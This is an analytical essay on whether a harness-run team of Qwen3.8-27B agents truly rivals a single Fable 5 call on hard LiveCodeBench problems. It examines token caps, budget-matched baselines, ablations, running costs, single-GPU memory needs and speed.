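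When a program fails a test, the model must also work out why. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), by Theo Olausson and colleagues, compared how well GPT-4 repaired its own programs when it explained the faults itself and when human programmers explained them. With the human explanations, GPT-4 repaired more than one and a half times as many programs. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still need to diagnose a fault after a test reveals it.

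*MemoCoder* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) improves repair with a team of agents that stores successful fixes and consults them when it meets similar errors. On three benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, the system beat plain prompting and ordinary self-repair by 3.1 to 12.1 per cent in pass@10 and by 1.4 to 14.5 per cent in pass@50. The stored fixes therefore help a model reach a correct program in at least one of ten or fifty attempts, but these scores don't measure whether the system can identify that attempt, which it must also do for a user who wants one program.

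The August harness doesn't carry notes from one problem to the next. This is an advantage for a benchmark because the score doesn't depend on the order of the problems.

### Splitting the work into roles

Giving the same model different roles can change how it uses its existing knowledge, but doesn't add to that knowledge. The roles can make the model plan before it writes a program and let each call handle one part of the job.

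Problem E of AtCoder Beginner Contest 397 shows how the harness can help. In a single call, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna tried to keep a set of unfinished path lengths for each part of a tree, and its 4,092-character program failed. In the harness, the brainstorming worker established that any point in the tree can have at most two unfinished paths, and another worker then wrote a correct program about half as long. The harness succeeded and the single call failed in only two of the five passes, so the benefit was unreliable even on this problem.

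Luna and its larger relative, GPT-5.6 Terra, never ran out of tokens, either alone or in the harness. Yet in the harness Luna's score rose from 70.4 to 81.2 per cent and Terra's from 80.8 to 88.0. Something besides extra tokens must have helped them, though it could have been the tests and repairs as much as the roles.

An earlier part of the experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the roles, because the original version of the harness didn't run public tests. With its written reasoning switched off, Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 33.4 per cent alone and 65.0 per cent in that harness. With reasoning on, it scored 86 per cent both ways. The obvious explanation is that the harness supplied planning that the model would otherwise do for itself. The runs without reasoning had a much lower token cap, but that doesn't explain the gain, which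 was even larger, from 33 to 76 per cent, in a further run without reasoning at the higher cap.

Claude Opus 5 went from 88 to 95 per cent in the original harness with its reasoning on, the highest score Gao and colleagues recorded for any system. This result comes from one pass through the problems, and they estimate that scores can vary by about 4.5 points between passes. The gain is still some evidence that roles can help a strong model even without tests.

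Assigning roles can also hurt performance. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B solved LeetCode problem 3765 in a single call using a shortcut. In the harness, the model found the same shortcut during brainstorming but rejected it as too error-prone. It chose a slower method instead, which a worker then implemented with a bug. Over five passes without reasoning, this model did no better in the harness than alone (27.4 against 28.2 per cent).

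A reviewer that is the same model as the coder has the same blind spots, even if it starts with an empty memory. It may catch a slip, because it reads the program without the train of thought that led to it. But if the model doesn't know a theorem or has misunderstood the task, the reviewer will probably approve the mistake. Test results matter so much in a team made of one model because they are the only information from outside it. Other researchers put different models in different roles, or train a model to coordinate the rest. Conductor, for example, is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to design how a team of workers communicates.

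Several earlier systems have combined all these methods. *Xolver*, a team of agents from 2025, retrieves earlier solutions, uses tools, has agents evaluate each other's work and refines its answers over several rounds. Running on the 32-billion-parameter open-weight model QwQ-32B, it often did better than much larger models, including Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's o3. With o3-mini-high, it scored 91.6 per cent on version 5 of LiveCodeBench. Because it uses so many methods together, a designer can't tell from its scores which of them to copy.

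The same is true of the 25.6 points that Qwen3.8-27B gained in August. Gao and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to dividing up the problem and keeping notes between calls. Their evidence comes from reading transcripts. They present one for each model, always from a case in which the single call failed and the harness succeeded. These cases show how the harness can help, but not how much each part contributed. Measuring that would take further runs with one part removed at a time, for example with the same roles but no public tests. There is also a dispute over whether role-playing teams still outperform a single agent with an equal budget.

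### What the harness and Memdoor's workflow use

The August harness combines roles, repair and a check against public tests, without a vote. Within a run, successive workers rewrite one program instead of making independent attempts at the problem, so the harness never has five finished programs to choose from. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore doesn't describe its score. The five passes over the benchmark were separate experiments, and Gao and colleagues averaged their scores instead of picking the best answers from among them.

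They suggest two additions, neither of which was part of the experiment, that would bring the setup closer to the methods above. Some workers could start from only the problem statement, without the notes or the current program, to give the manager an independent attempt for comparison. The harness could also generate more tests and run each candidate on them before accepting it.

Less is certain about team-solve, the Memdoor workflow that scored 9.8. According to Blanco, it divides the work and shares files on disk, as the August harness does. If Memdoor's developer copied the later version of that harness, team-solve probably also checks its solutions against public tests and then repairs them.

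*Une équipe de 5 modèles Qwen3.8-27B bat Fable 5 sur LiveCodeBench Hard* mentions parallel tasks, which are a general feature of Memdoor workflows and so are poor evidence that team-solve runs several attempts in parallel. There is no report that team-solve uses voting.

### When the model runs out of tokens

Qwen3.8-27B has a weakness that makes it unusually likely to benefit from a harness. It often keeps reasoning until it reaches the token cap. Gao and colleagues counted how often this happened in August:

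| System | Token cap per call | Calls that hit the cap | Attempts with no program | Problems solved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, single call | 128,000 | 150 of 500 | 35 of 500 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, single call | 250,000 | 124 of 500 | 21 of 500 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B in the harness | 128,000 | 108 of 3,235 | 0 of 500 | 92.4 |
| Fable 5, single call | 128,000 | 3 of 500 | 9 of 500 | 90.4 |

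Nearly a third of the single calls hit the lower token cap, compared with about 3 per cent of the calls in the harness. Doubling the cap helped surprisingly little. In eight of the calls with the higher cap, the model became unstable and used all 250,000 tokens without writing a program. In one of them, it repeated the same short phrase 7,743 times.

Most calls that hit the cap contained a program, often in the middle of the reasoning. The model had reached an answer and then kept checking it. The harness limits this by giving each worker one task and saving the result to disk. When a worker hits the cap, a short new call summarises its reasoning for the next worker.

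It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from avoiding failures where a single call runs out of tokens. The single calls failed 166 times out of 500, and 35 of those failures produced no program. The harness solved 28 of those 35 cases, which accounts for 5.6 of the 25.6 points gained. But at least 115 other calls hit the token cap and still left a program for the grader, which may have been an unfinished draft. Depending on how many of those programs were wrong, running out of tokens could have contributed to between about a fifth and nine tenths of the failures.

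The harness also solved 106 of the 131 cases (81 per cent) where the single call had produced a wrong program, almost the same as its 80 per cent on the empty answers. The single call succeeded and the harness failed in only 6 of the 500 pairs of attempts.

Qwen3.8-27B also ran out of tokens in another test, which had a lower cap of about 94,000. It hit the cap on 13 LiveCodeBench problems and scored 83 out of 100, according to AICrier's *Qwen3.8 Coder390 Tames Runaway Reasoning* (2026), an item on a site that summarises news for AI developers. The figures come from the model card for Coder390, a retrained version of Qwen3.8-27B that the user nerkyor published on the website Hugging Face. Coder390 hit the cap on only 3 problems and scored 90.

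The person who retrained the model had an interest in the original looking worse, and AICrier notes that the evaluation was self-reported. The 83 also can't be compared directly with the 66.8 from August, because the cap was different and the problems may have been easier. If all 13 cut-off problems counted as failures, the original model solved 83 of the 87 problems it finished. Coder390 finished ten more and solved seven more, which still suggests that many of the cut-off problems were within the model's ability. It also means that extra training can prevent some cut-offs without a team of agents.

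Retrying may fix failures like these, since a new attempt may take a shorter route to the answer, but it won't always. On problem G of AtCoder Beginner Contest 397, Qwen3.8-27B found the right approach in a single call, then used up its 250,000 tokens questioning special cases. Single calls failed this problem in all five passes, so five independent attempts would have produced no correct answer to select. The harness solved it every time. In the run that Gao and colleagues describe, the harness wrote the same approach into the plan and had a worker turn it into a program, using five calls in total.

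That problem may be an exception. If Qwen3.8-27B had the same 66.8 per cent chance of solving every problem, its single-call score would vary by about 4.7 points between passes. The interval in the August results implies about 4.2, so Qwen seems to fail largely different problems each time, whereas Fable 5 mostly fails the same ones. Under a beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe such variation, the estimated pass@5 of the single calls is about 96 per cent, higher than the harness's 92.4. The estimate is rough because it rests on only five passes, and anything from 79 per cent to nearly 100 would fit the data.

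Reaching 96 per cent would also require choosing a correct program every time. Public tests could help with the 73 problems where the harness can run them, but the other 27 would need voting or tests that the model writes itself. Gao and colleagues released the programs from all five single-call passes, so anyone can count how many problems have at least one correct program and how often the public tests would have selected a correct one.

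## Whether a team against a single call is a fair comparison

Anyone who goes from the scores in *Une équipe de 5 modèles Qwen3.8-27B bat Fable 5 sur LiveCodeBench Hard* to the belief that a team of small models is better than Fable 5 relies on four premises:

1. Both systems worked on the same problems.
2. The same rules decided which programs counted as correct.
3. The two systems put in comparable effort.
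4. Teamwork caused the gain.

The premises about problems and grading are well supported for the August experiment. Gao and colleagues gave both systems the same 100 problems and graded both with the same repaired grader. They had also used those problems in their earlier work on the harness, which may favour the team a little.

Many published comparisons fail even on these points. In the first week of September, four companies launched models with scores on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering: 67.4 per cent for Fable 5.1, 73.7 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that these scores don't come from one controlled experiment. The companies tested their own models and took many of their rivals' scores from leaderboards or each other's announcements. Different companies'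 figures for the same model could differ widely. On the AutomationBench test, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9 per cent according to Anthropic and 50.3 per cent according to Meta.

Marie attributes gaps of this size to differences in the test version, tools, budgets, scoring or harness, which the companies only partly disclosed. The harness also sets the time limit and how server failures are treated, and either can change a score. SWE-agent, an early coding harness, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without any change to the model.

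By that standard the August experiment is unusually open. Gao and colleagues ran Fable 5 themselves, stated its effort setting and token cap, and released their code and the output of every attempt. But the experiment still fits one of Marie's complaints, that the system a company or research group is presenting often gets the newest harness and carefully tuned settings, while its rivals get less attention. Qwen3.8-27B had a purpose-built harness that its designers had already revised once, while Fable 5 had a single call at its default effort. The November rerun is harder to judge because the origin of its 8.0 is unclear.

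### Calls, tokens, time and money

The team of Qwen agents made about six and a half calls per attempt in August, and Fable 5 made one. These counts alone don't show whether the comparison is fair, because a call can be almost any length. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, asked Qwen3.8-27B for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. At its default effort, which Gao and colleagues also used, the model generated 22,276 reasoning tokens and took 21 minutes to answer this one request.

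Fable 5 also reasons at length within its call. Its cap of 128,000 tokens leaves room to plan, draft a program, notice a mistake and start again, which is much of what the harness does in separate calls. Its important limitation was that it could not run the program and see the result.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proposes six measures of effort for comparing teams with single agents: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts, and uses of outside tools such as a test runner. No experiment can match two different designs on all six, so researchers should choose which to match before they see the results.

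The choice matters a great deal in practice. Together AI's *GLM-5.3 vs. Claude Fable 5 on DeepSWE* (2026) compares Fable 5 with an open-weight model on 113 tasks, using the benchmark's published records. The two solved almost the same share at the first attempt, 69.7 per cent for Fable 5 and 69.0 for GLM-5.3, but their effort looks different in each unit:

| Average per attempt | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 |
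|---|---|---|
| Steps | 124 | 85 |
| Output tokens | 80,000 | 114,000 |
| Minutes | 35 | 34 |
| Cost in dollars | 3.99 | 21.63 |

GLM-5.3 took more steps than Fable 5 but used fewer tokens. The two took about the same time, but Fable 5 cost more than five times as much. Together AI sells access to GLM-5.3, so the company had a reason to put the cost in its headline.

Tokens are a good unit for comparing Qwen3.8-27B with itself. The number of calls that hit the cap in August suggests that the team's extra effort was smaller than its number of calls implies. Of the 500 single calls, 150 reached the 128,000-token cap, and those alone come to 38,400 tokens per attempt when averaged over all 500. The team's 108 capped calls come to about 27,600 tokens per attempt. For the team to use six and a half times as many tokens as the single calls, its other calls would have had to average more than 35,000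 tokens each, which seems too many when they include writing a short plan and approving a finished program.

Tokens are a much worse unit for comparing Qwen3.8-27B with Fable 5 than for comparing runs of the same model. A larger model generally does more arithmetic for each token, so outsiders can't convert Fable 5's tokens into computation without knowing its size.

Time depends on the equipment and software as well as the model. The retrained version of Qwen3.8-27B that AICrier describes normally produces about 46 tokens a second. Two forms of speculative decoding, in which a fast method predicts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them, raise this to about 91 and 180, so the same answer can take about a quarter of the time. The team also works mostly in sequence, because the manager needs one worker's result before it can assign the next task. Five independent calls could run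 in parallel and finish when the slowest one did. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore asks researchers to state whether they are reporting the total time of all calls or the time a user would wait.

Monetary cost can be compared across different models, and it is what a buyer pays. But prices can change even when the systems don't.

### When the comparison is fair

*PACE* also includes a rule for comparing systems that used unequal effort. A team gets credit for a gain only if it outscores a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource. If a baseline used no more than the team and scored at least as well, the gain is ruled out. Otherwise, the result is undetermined.

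Sajjadi Mohammadabadi wrote the rule for teams and single agents that have the same models available, but the reasoning also applies here. Fable 5 used fewer calls than the team, so by that measure beating it proves little. But Fable 5 cost more, if Gao and colleagues are right that their system costs "a Fifth the Price". Matching a baseline that is five times as expensive is a fairly demanding test.

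The best argument for the comparison is that a buyer chooses between complete systems and has no particular reason to care how many calls each one makes internally. If a cheap team solves the same share of problems as an expensive single call, that is useful to know, and it would be odd to disqualify the team for making more calls.

But the argument supports a narrower claim than the headline. Many people who buy Fable 5 for programming use it inside a coding agent that can read files, run tests and try again, as in the DeepSWE records, where it took 85 steps per attempt. These buyers would be choosing between a Qwen team and Fable 5 in a coding agent, and neither the August experiment nor the November rerun tested Fable 5 that way.

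### Six runs to separate the model from the harness

Even if the comparison is fair to a buyer, it doesn't show that teamwork caused the result. The headline compares a Qwen team with a single Fable 5 call, so both the model and the harness differ. Separating their effects would take six runs, with each model tested in three ways: a single call, five calls with a simple method of selection, and the full workflow. We could then measure the effect of the model or the harness while holding the other fixed.

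| Run | August, out of 100 | November, out of 10 | What it shows or would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3.8-27B call | 66.8 | not reported | where the small model starts |
| Five Qwen3.8-27B calls with selection | not reported | not reported | how much extra attempts achieve without teamwork |
| Qwen3.8-27B team | 92.4 | 9.6 (9.8 in Memdoor's workflow) | what the small model achieves with full support |
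| One Fable 5 call | 90.4 | 8.0 | where the large model starts |
| Five Fable 5 calls with selection | not reported | not reported | whether the team keeps up when Fable 5 can retry |
| Fable 5 in the same workflow | not run | not reported | whether the large model leads when both have the same support |

The August experiment includes one clean comparison of harnesses, between a single Qwen3.8-27B call and the Qwen3.8-27B team. The team scored 25.6 points higher, which is strong evidence that something in the harness helps, but not that the teamwork does.

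The starting point of 66.8 may also be too low. On LiveCodeBench as a whole, a single Qwen3.8-27B scores 90.3, about the same as Fable 5. If a third of those problems are hard, the model must solve about 71 per cent of the hard ones to reach 90.3 overall, assuming it solves all the others, or about 77 per cent if it solves 97 per cent of the others. Against a starting point in that range, the team's gain would be about 15 to 21 points. This rough calculation suggests that the team's score comes partly from Qwen3.8-27B's own ability at contest problems, and that less of it comes from teamwork than the 66.8 starting point implies.

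Five Qwen calls with selection would be the most informative of the missing runs, and one of the easiest, because programs from five single-call passes are already public. If a simple selection method scored around 90 on them, the roles and shared notes would have added very little. A score of 75 would mean that selection doesn't explain most of the gain. Any new calls should use the temperature that Qwen recommends, because the lower one in the August experiment tends to make repeated answers more alike, which leaves fewer distinct answers to select from.

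### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Researchers have often found that a team's advantage shrinks or disappears when the single agent also gets several attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed 14 pairings of a model and a benchmark that Choi and colleagues tested in 2025. A single run averaged 67.0 per cent, and five agents that debated their answers averaged 71.5. A majority vote among the answers that the same five agents gave before debating averaged 74.7. The vote also needed less computation because it skipped the debate.

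The audit in *PACE* covers nine studies and finds the same pattern on a larger scale. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer from a model that always chose its most likely next token. In 53 of those, the team no longer led when the baseline was several sampled answers. Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the baseline.

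Debates are also more expensive than the number of agents suggests, because each agent reads what the others wrote. *PACE* gives the number of single answers that would use as many tokens as a debate among K agents over T rounds:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes itself, the rest being the prompt. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.8, this comes to 26 answers. A five-agent debate that beats a vote among five answers may therefore still have had about five times the budget. The August harness should have a smaller overhead than this, since its workers read one page of notes and the current program instead of everyone's full answers.

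*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. Single agents and teams had the same reasoning-token budget, set in advance, which the teams divided among their members. The tests used four models, including an older Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The single agent was the best system, or statistically level with the best, at every budget except the smallest. At 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0 per cent and debating teams 38.0. The teams did better at the smallest budget, 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning by either.

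Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Agents write their messages to each other from the full problem and the reasoning so far, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than that material does. An ideal reader of the full material would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long context.

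Qwen3.8-27B fits that exception unusually well. The harness may help mainly by keeping the model from reasoning all the way to the token cap. If so, a version that stops sooner, such as the retrained one AICrier describes, should gain less from the same harness.

The theory also leaves out outside information, such as test results. The August harness had no test results for the 27 LeetCode problems, so anyone with the released files could check whether the team gained as much on those as on the other 73. If it did, the tests were not the main cause of the gain.

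*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment of this kind, tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, and its benchmarks included real programming tasks. It held the tools and prompts constant and gave each single agent proportionally more rounds of work to match a team's overall allowance. The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a team with a manager raised the average score from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, because its members could research different parts of a question at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored lower than the single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent in relative terms.

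Teams also did slightly worse on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Single agents fixed 52.2 per cent of the bugs, and teams with a manager, the structure closest to the August harness, fixed 50.6 per cent. Each combination was tested on only 20 bugs, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues estimate from all six benchmarks that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of the tasks.

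Qwen3.8-27B was well above that level, at 66.8 per cent, and still gained 25.6 points. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the August experiment didn't match budgets and contest problems are a different kind of task. Kim and colleagues studied tasks in which an agent has to explore an environment over many steps and mistakes build up. They note that on self-contained exercises such as HumanEval, earlier teams improved steadily as they added agents. LiveCodeBench is closer to HumanEval, since the problem statement contains everything the solver needs.

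These three works should not count as three independent findings, because the nine studies in the *PACE* audit appear to include the other two. Much of the evidence also comes from questions with short answers, which are easier to vote on than programs. A team may therefore have a better chance of beating repeated attempts in programming than in these studies. The August experiment can't show whether it does, because it didn't compare the team with repeated attempts, the baseline that eliminated many of the gains in the audit.

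### What more attempts would do for Fable 5

Fable 5 also gets better results from several attempts, though it gains less than small models do. The blog post *How Good Are GLM5.2, Claude Fable 5, and Others* reports five attempts by each model at 250 tasks that involved translating code, querying databases or analysing company results. The tasks had never been published, so contamination is unlikely. Fable 5 ran at the same effort setting as in August.

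| Model | One attempt (per cent) | At least one success in five (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 17.3 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 23.9 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 35.6 | 56.4 |
| Fable 5 | 55.3 | 67.6 |

Five attempts by the largest Qwen3.5 model, which is open-weight, narrowly beat a single attempt by Fable 5, provided that something can pick out the successful run. When Fable 5 also gets five attempts, it is ahead again, by 11 points.

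If Fable 5's failures were independent, five attempts would have solved about 98 per cent of the tasks, so here too it must fail many tasks repeatedly.

In the DeepSWE records that Together AI analysed, extra attempts helped Fable 5 almost as much as they helped GLM-5.3, a cheaper model. Fable 5 solved 69.7 per cent of the tasks with one attempt, 77.1 per cent with two and 84.1 per cent with four. GLM-5.3 matched it with one attempt and reached 87.6 per cent with four. These are again pass@k figures.

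Fable 5 has much less room to improve on the 100 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. With perfect selection, the beta-binomial estimate is about 93 per cent for five Fable 5 calls, compared with about 96 for five Qwen calls. These rough figures suggest that more attempts would bring Fable 5 about level with the Qwen team's 92.4, so the August result doesn't depend much on Fable 5 having only one. The exact number could be calculated from the stored Fable 5 programs.

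Putting Fable 5 in the workflow is a different matter, since the harness can change how a model approaches a problem as well as how often it tries. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi has a simple model of when discussion between agents helps. Let a be the share of wrong answers that a round of discussion corrects, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. The round raises the score only if the starting accuracy is below

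a / (a + b)

If a round corrects 30 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 10 per cent of right ones, it raises the score only of a model that starts below 75 per cent. At those rates, a model starting at 66.8 per cent, like Qwen3.8-27B, would gain about 3 points, and one starting at 90.4 per cent, like Fable 5, would lose about 6.

The rates would be different for Fable 5, and a program that has passed its tests is harder to spoil than an opinion in a debate. The closest evidence from the August paper is mixed. The original harness helped Claude Opus 5 but didn't help Kimi K3 when its reasoning was on. If Fable 5 gained 7 points, as Opus 5 did, it would score about 97 and be ahead of the Qwen team again.

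Gao and colleagues left this run out because of the cost, but they could do a much smaller one by running Fable 5 in the harness on the ten or so problems that it usually fails and twenty that it usually solves. That would take about 30 attempts instead of 500 and give a first estimate of how many of Fable 5's failures the harness would correct and how many of its successes would become failures.

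## What the team costs to run

The team of five Qwen3.8-27B models costs about four-fifths as much to run as Fable 5. The GitHub repository for the August experiment advertises "Fable 5 Level Coding for a Fifth the Price - or on a Single GPU". Because those words follow a claim about the five Qwen models, most readers will conclude that the team costs a fifth as much as Fable 5.

The one-fifth price in the repository's title refers to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, not the Qwen team. The abstract of the first version of *Zero-Shot Self-Orchestration with Ledger-Based Control for Improved LLM Coding Performance* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of running 100 problems once as $61.11 for Fable 5, $51.75 for the Qwen team and $11.71 for Terra in the harness. The title seems to combine Terra's price with the Qwen team's single GPU. Anyone can host Qwen's weights, but Terra is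 a closed model, and its score in the harness was slightly below Fable 5's.

Fable 5 cost about 1.3 times as much as the Qwen team. Matching a model five times as expensive would have been a strong point in the team's favour.

### Tokens and prices

Providers charge separately for input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes, including its reasoning). If one kind dominates the bill, the comparison comes down to

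relative cost = ratio of tokens used × ratio of prices per token

If the team used ten times as many tokens as Claude Fable 5, each token would have to cost a fiftieth as much for the team to cost a fifth as much to run.

The Qwen team used about 15.5 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. Anthropic's list price for Fable 5 at the time was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In their September revision, Gao and colleagues priced Qwen3.8-27B at about $0.21 and $2.55, so each output token cost about 5.1% as much. The team's output tokens therefore cost about 79% as much as Fable 5's in total, and with input tokens included, the team cost about 78% as much to run.

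| System | Output tokens per attempt | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 100 problems | Problems solved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, single call | 12,000 | $50 | $61.11 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B in the harness | 186,000 | $2.55 | $47.82 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, single call | 74,000 | $2.55 | about $19 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in the harness | 7,900 | $12 | $11.71 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, single call | 2,700 | $12 | $3.41 | 80.8 |

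The Qwen team would cost a fifth as much as Fable 5 if the team's output tokens sold for about 65 cents per million.

The team is expensive more because Qwen3.8-27B reasons so much than because of the harness. Even Qwen's single calls cost more than five times as much as Terra's and solved fewer problems. The harness multiplied Qwen's output by 2.5, which is not unusually wasteful. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) found that teams of GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents on another coding benchmark.

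Output makes up more than 99 per cent of the Qwen team's bill, so the manager's repeated reading of the notes costs almost nothing. Shorter reasoning would save far more than cutting that reading. Unsloth's guide to running the model, *Qwen3.8*, gives the default reasoning effort as "extra high", so it can be lowered. To reach a fifth of Fable 5's cost, the team would have to write about a quarter as many tokens as it does now. There is no published score for the harness at a lower effort setting.

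### How firm the saving is

Nobody paid $47.82 for the Qwen runs. Gao and colleagues used their own server and estimated the cost from what hosting companies charge. Those charges vary enough to decide the comparison:

- At the September paper's rates, the team costs 78 per cent as much as Fable 5.
- At the first version's rates, $0.35 for input and $2.75 for output, it costs 85 per cent as much.
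- At $0.45 and $3.20, it costs 99 per cent as much. A commenter copied these rates from the gateway OpenRouter in August, in the forum thread that anana_ opened under the title *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*.

Gao and colleagues calculate that the saving disappears at 1.28 times their September rates, and call this a larger uncertainty than any of their p-values. The saving also depends on which problems are used. In the first version, it was consistent across the five passes (p = 0.005) but varied so much from problem to problem that a test across problems gave p = 0.20. With a different hundred problems, Fable 5 could plausibly have been cheaper.

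These prices are from August and September, and Mowshowitz says the latest Fable, 5.2, is considerably cheaper than 5.1. If a newer Fable matched Fable 5's score for 22 per cent less, the Qwen team would lose its cost advantage. A lower price per token would not guarantee that saving, because a new model may also use more tokens. Qwen's price can fall too, as the difference between the two versions of the paper suggests.

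Qwen3.8-Flash-Next offers a much safer saving. Blanco reports that it scored 93.0 and cost 9 per cent as much as Fable 5 in the harness, or about $5.50 for the 100 problems. No plausible change in Fable's price would erase that saving. But its weights would take up about 125 GB at eight bits per parameter, so it is a poor match for the other half of the slogan.

### The bill for Memdoor's rerun

For the November rerun, Blanco gives a median of $0.39 and 40 minutes per attempt with Memdoor's workflow, and a total of $35.79 for all 50 attempts. That averages $0.72 per attempt, nearly twice the median. Since half the attempts cost $0.39 or less, the other half must have averaged at least $1.04.

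The average is the better guide to a bill, because a user pays for the long runs as well as the short ones. Memdoor's workflow averaged 72 cents per attempt, compared with 61 cents for Fable 5 in August. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since Fable 5 did badly on these ten problems and may have reasoned longer on them than usual. Its stored outputs from August would show what it cost on the same ten.

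### Fitting the team on one graphics card

The single-GPU claim is better supported. The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. For 27 billion parameters, that is 54 GB at 16 bits, 27 GB at 8 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits.

Real files are somewhat larger, especially at 4 bits, because people who compress models usually leave the most sensitive parts uncompressed. The model card *Qwen3.8 27B GPTQ Int4* lists 55.56 GB for the original and 19.54 GB for a 4-bit version that keeps eleven groups of components at full precision.

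One copy of the weights can serve any number of agents, but each active call needs memory for its own context, the text it has read and written so far. A commenter in anana_'s thread puts this at 13 GB for 200,000 tokens, or about 65 kilobytes per token. A call that runs to the experiment's cap of 128,000 tokens would therefore need about 8 GB. Adding that to the memory that Unsloth recommends for the model gives a rough budget:

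| Bits per parameter | Recommended for the model | With one call at the cap | With five calls at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56 GB | 64 GB | 98 GB |
| 8 | 31 GB | 39 GB | 73 GB |
| 4 | 16–19 GB | 24–27 GB | 58–61 GB |

The August harness never reaches the five-call column's worst case on a single problem, because it runs its calls one after another. The average call generated about 29,000 tokens, which take less than 2 GB. The whole team fits on one 48 GB workstation card at 8 bits, the precision Gao and colleagues used.

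The model fits more tightly on a gaming card. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) gives 24 GB of memory as workable and 32 GB as comfortable, though the site carries affiliate links to the hardware it discusses. gittensor-model-hub says its 4-bit version, *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4-RTX5090*, can use the model's full context of 262,144 tokens on a 32 GB card. At 65 kilobytes per token, that context alone would take 17 GB, so they have probably compressed the context as well as the weights.

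Context memory also helps explain why such a small model is fairly expensive to rent. A hosting company loads the weights once for all its customers but must store a separate context for each. According to the same commenter, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger model, needs only 1 GB for 200,000 tokens, so more customers can share a server.

### Speed

Gao and colleagues don't name their graphics card or report running times, but their token counts allow an estimate. An average attempt by the Qwen team produces 186,000 output tokens, nearly all of them in sequence.

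A user in anana_'s thread measured 39 tokens a second with a 4-bit Qwen model of this size on an RTX 3090, an older 24 GB gaming card. At that speed, the average attempt would take 80 minutes. Another user ran the preceding model, Qwen3.6-27B, on two RTX 5090 cards with speculative decoding and got 60 to 80 tokens a second, at which an attempt would take 39 to 52 minutes. The fastest figure for a retrained Qwen3.8-27B was 180 tokens a second, which would take 17 minutes. OpenRouter showed 27 tokens a second in August, which would take nearly two hours.

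Fable 5 uses about 12,000 tokens per problem. In the DeepSWE records it produced 114,000 tokens in 34 minutes, including the time it spent running tools, so a contest problem should take it less than four minutes. The Qwen team saves 13 cents per problem at the September rates but takes an extra half-hour, which isn't worth it if someone is waiting. The delay may not matter for a batch of tasks left overnight.

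Software also affects speed. Tom's Hardware warns in *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* that plenty of memory can't make up for bottlenecks in the program that runs the model. Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop* (2026) describes running a coding agent on a machine with 64 GB of memory, and reports that a software update alone raised the rate of generation steps by 14 per cent.

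### What compression does to the code

The 8-bit model's score of 92.4 may not apply to the 4-bit versions that fit on gaming cards, and there is little good evidence about the difference. The makers of the GPTQ version did not compare it with the original because the original would not fit on their 32 GB card.

In the most useful account, another user in anana_'s thread had both versions plan, research and write an extension for a coding tool several times. The results were roughly similar in quality, but the 4-bit version did two to three times as much reasoning, apparently because it made more mistakes and had to recover from them. This is one person's test, and the user acknowledges that the software, rather than the compression, could be the cause.

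If the same happened in the harness, an 80-minute attempt could take three or four hours. More calls would also hit the token cap. A 4-bit team might still score about as well, but that would need testing.

### Owning the hardware

Anyone running the model at home pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. Popular AI lists a 48 GB workstation card that draws 300 watts and can read 1,344 GB from its memory each second. At 8 bits, the card has to read all 27 GB of weights for every token, so it can produce at most about 50 tokens a second without speculative decoding. At that speed, the average attempt would take at least an hour and use about 0.3 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the card's electricity would cost about 6 cents per attempt, compared with 61 cents for a Fable 5 call.

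If the card cost $4,000, an illustrative figure, the owner would need about 7,300 attempts to recover the money, or ten months of running day and night. Working on several problems at once would shorten that time considerably, because the card can serve several calls each time it reads the weights. Few individual programmers have that much work for it, though a company might.

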